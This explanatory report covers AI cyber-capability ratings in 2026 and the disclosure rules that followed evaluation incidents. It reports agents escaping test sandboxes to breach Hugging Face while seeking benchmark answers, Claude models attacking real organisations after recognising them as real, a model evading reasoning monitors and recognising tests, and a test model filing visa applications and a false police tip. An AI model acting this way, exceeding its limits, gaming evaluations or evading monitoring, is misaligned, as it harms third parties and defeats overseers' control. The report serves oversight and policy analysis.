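GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached the Critical cyber level. Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the recent browser flaws and Sol in 50.5%, according to Infobae. Sol costs developers a quarter as much per token as the new Astra. OpenAI had rated Sol's September predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, only High, so its cheaper line reached Critical within about eight weeks of the flagship.

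Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. As in September, no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate research. The new models were better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra but less useful on permitted security tasks. Both had been easier to jailbreak in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests.

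In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi credited OpenAI with reporting these regressions plainly, but doubted that its monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when the stakes were highest. He was particularly concerned that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of recognising tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the same cyber rating as GPT-6 Astra, despite its much higher success rate on recent flaws. The framework has no level above Critical, so a more dangerous model would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Unless OpenAI adds a higher level, readers will have to rely on individual test results to see how quickly the danger is growing.

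## Evaluations that reached real systems, and the reporting rules that followed

In 2026, models from several developers broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The rules described so far mostly concern what developers must report about a model's abilities, but these breaches raised the question of what developers must disclose when a test goes wrong.

### The breaches and how they became public

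In July OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, with their usual classifiers switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the benchmark's answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, on OpenAI's own systems.

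OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, about whether the test machines had internet access.

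Meta acknowledged a similar case in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) links to an NPR report of 8 August about an outside firm that Meta's model breached and a Wall Street Journal report about three companies that Google's Gemini hacked.

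| Developer | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Who was told | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 11 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Law enforcement, by Hugging Face; Hugging Face, by OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Irregular and the three organisations, on 27 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unclear | By 8 August | Unclear | Meta |
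| Google | Unclear | By 16 October | Unclear | Unclear; the Wall Street Journal reported it |

The table is probably far from complete. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

### How long disclosure took

Hugging Face announced the breach five days after it began, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. OpenAI had not known this for most of those ten days, though Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* treats the whole period as a delay in telling the victim.

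*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows how little OpenAI knew about the attack. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had also affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

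OpenAI could have stopped the tests sooner. In late May, an internal team noticed models reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI disclosed these warnings in a technical report in late August, about three months after the first one.

Anthropic's delay was longer. Its earliest incidents date from April, so it disclosed them 91 to 120 days later. But once it began its review on 23 July, it found all three cases within a day. It contacted the organisations three days after that and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

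Both companies disclosed the breaches within a week of identifying them. A legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery might have brought Anthropic's public statement forward by three days, but it would not have shortened the months that passed before anyone looked. Only a rule requiring developers to monitor their tests or review the logs promptly would do that. Without such a rule, a developer that checks its logs less often has fewer incidents to report.

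Relying on victims to report breaches would not be enough either. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it publicly, which gave OpenAI the chance to make the connection, but the organisations that Anthropic reached would have had nothing to report.

Prompt incident reports also need follow-up, because a developer's first explanation may be incomplete. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models to attack and had wrongly told them they had no internet access. Anthropic later found two recurring alignment problems: Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. OpenAI similarly added in its August report that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

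Both companies brought in outside investigators. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and the research group Redwood Research assessed its models' behaviour. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an extendable eight-week investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. According to Johnson, critics object that the companies rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups instead of established incident response firms. CrowdStrike's involvement partly answers that criticism for OpenAI. However, a security firm can trace an intrusion through a network but may be less able than a research group to judge why a model attempted it.

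### What a breach reveals about hacking ability

An accidental breach can provide evidence that ordinary cyber tests cannot. The usual cyber ranges have no security team responding, but Hugging Face had one, which eventually detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI said the incident implied that the abilities its models showed in tests carried over to real settings. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so rules that apply only at release would not have required a report on its abilities.

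Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence about the limits of its models' skill, because the models used basic techniques and did not exploit any complex flaws. They are better evidence of the models' judgement, since Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautioned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

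### Anthropic's pause in testing

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found runs that might have reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had temporarily paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It had also briefly paused its own tests of those models.

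Pausing outside evaluations was sensible, since Anthropic did not yet know how many tests had the same fault. But a pause also reduces the independent evidence about models close to release. If a law required outside cyber tests before every launch, a developer in this position would have to delay the launch, find a safer test environment or ask for an exemption.

### Whether any law required a report

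No US federal law specifically required OpenAI or Anthropic to report these incidents as AI incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that Congress had not defined such an incident or decided how companies should report one, and that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Only California's law, one of three state laws, was in force, and it generally requires injury or very large losses for an incident to count as critical. It also covers AI that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A regulator might argue that agents deceived OpenAI by evading its automated security checks, but would also have to show that increase in risk.

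The EU's AI Act comes closer, requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said the intrusion was driven mainly by an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the duties may apply to part of the incident if that model was already on the EU market. In any case, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI in July.

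If the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from the day each company identified its models' role, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report and Anthropic until 29 July. Neither company mentioned a report to the AI Office or any US agency in its July account.

Other laws may still penalise the breach itself. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents. A class action in California alleges that the breach violated the state's computer fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These proceedings can force a company to hand over evidence, but only after someone learns of a breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces, which record what engineers asked for and what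 the agents did.

### The White House Accord

The US government responded in the autumn with a voluntary accord, a demand for incident reports and a set of recommended practices. None of these requires a developer to report the results of cyber-capability tests before release. The framework under Executive Order 14409 covers such tests, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). According to Axios' sources, it also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause.

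Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" through internal controls and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. Outsiders are to assess the controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on them. The administration announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start.

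Monitoring a model's capabilities would presumably include testing how well it can hack. But the accord, as Duball describes it, does not commit companies to publish the results or send them to the government. A company could therefore find that an unreleased model was far better at hacking than its predecessor and tell its board, but no one outside the company, before the launch.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to the following deadlines.

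| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

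The deadlines are awkward because the auditor may start work a month before the standards exist. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be less independent when checking compliance with them. The published terms also don't specify whether all six companies will use the same standards. If each company writes its own, a clean audit may mean much less at one than at another.

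The deadlines focus on preventing models from misbehaving. They could make another Hugging Face incident less likely and give a company's directors better information about its controls. None of them is for reporting test results or incidents to anyone outside the companies.

### The demand for incident reports

The administration took a firmer line on 9 October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that Anthropic had told the State Department the day before that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications. The model had submitted one in May and 19 in August through a public form. A department official said the department had processed none of them and no one had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

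Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the State Department learned of them at least eight days later and more than four months after the first application. A test of hacking skill would probably not have predicted this behaviour, because filling in a public form requires no hacking.

In response, leaders of the task force that Trump had created five days earlier told Axios that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They said companies must also work with those affected, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat. The officials said this was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

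The demand has much less legal substance than that wording suggests. The full statement cites no statute and sets no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the accord, but Curi and colleagues report that the requirement applies to all AI companies, including those that did not sign it. The statement also does not define an incident or name the office that should receive reports. "Immediately" could mean within hours of an alert or after the company has confirmed what happened.

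Large American developers still have good reason to comply. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies, and a senior Pentagon official, whose department may buy the developers' models.

### The October practices

A week later, on 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices, which they described as voluntary, for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Two of the practices cover the same subject as the task force's statement, so their voluntary status is good evidence that the statement had not created an enforceable duty to report.

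The practices concern what the agencies call an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's security measures or its explicit or implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

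OpenAI's breach fits this definition well, because its agents left an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's three incidents are harder to classify, but they are better read as fitting it too. No one had told the models to attack real companies, and the exercise surely implied a ban on doing so. Anthropic could argue that the models followed instructions, since it had told them to attack and had set no limits on where they could look. But on that reading, careless instructions would put a serious breach outside the definition.

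For reporting, the agencies recommend that organisations:

- meet any legal duties they already have, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA
- voluntarily share AI-specific information about control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA
- give the public details, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Including near misses is an improvement. OpenAI's warnings in May and June might have qualified, and an agency that knew about them could have asked other developers to check their own tests before July. Fear of later disclosure may still discourage companies from voluntarily reporting near misses.

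To make the reports more useful, developers should also define what each agent may do, place decoys that reveal when an agent exceeds those limits, and preserve the model's weights and the test environment for investigators. Outside auditors should assess the controls, and senior leaders should approve any decision to start or resume a test. ExecutiveGov notes that the agencies based the practices on existing federal guidance for cybersecurity incidents, so many security teams will find the procedure familiar.

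The practices include no deadline for sharing information and no request for a model's scores on hacking tests. A report on a control incident might still reveal a lot about a model's abilities, but officials would receive it only because the test had gone wrong. A Senate bill would go further by requiring large companies that supply AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.
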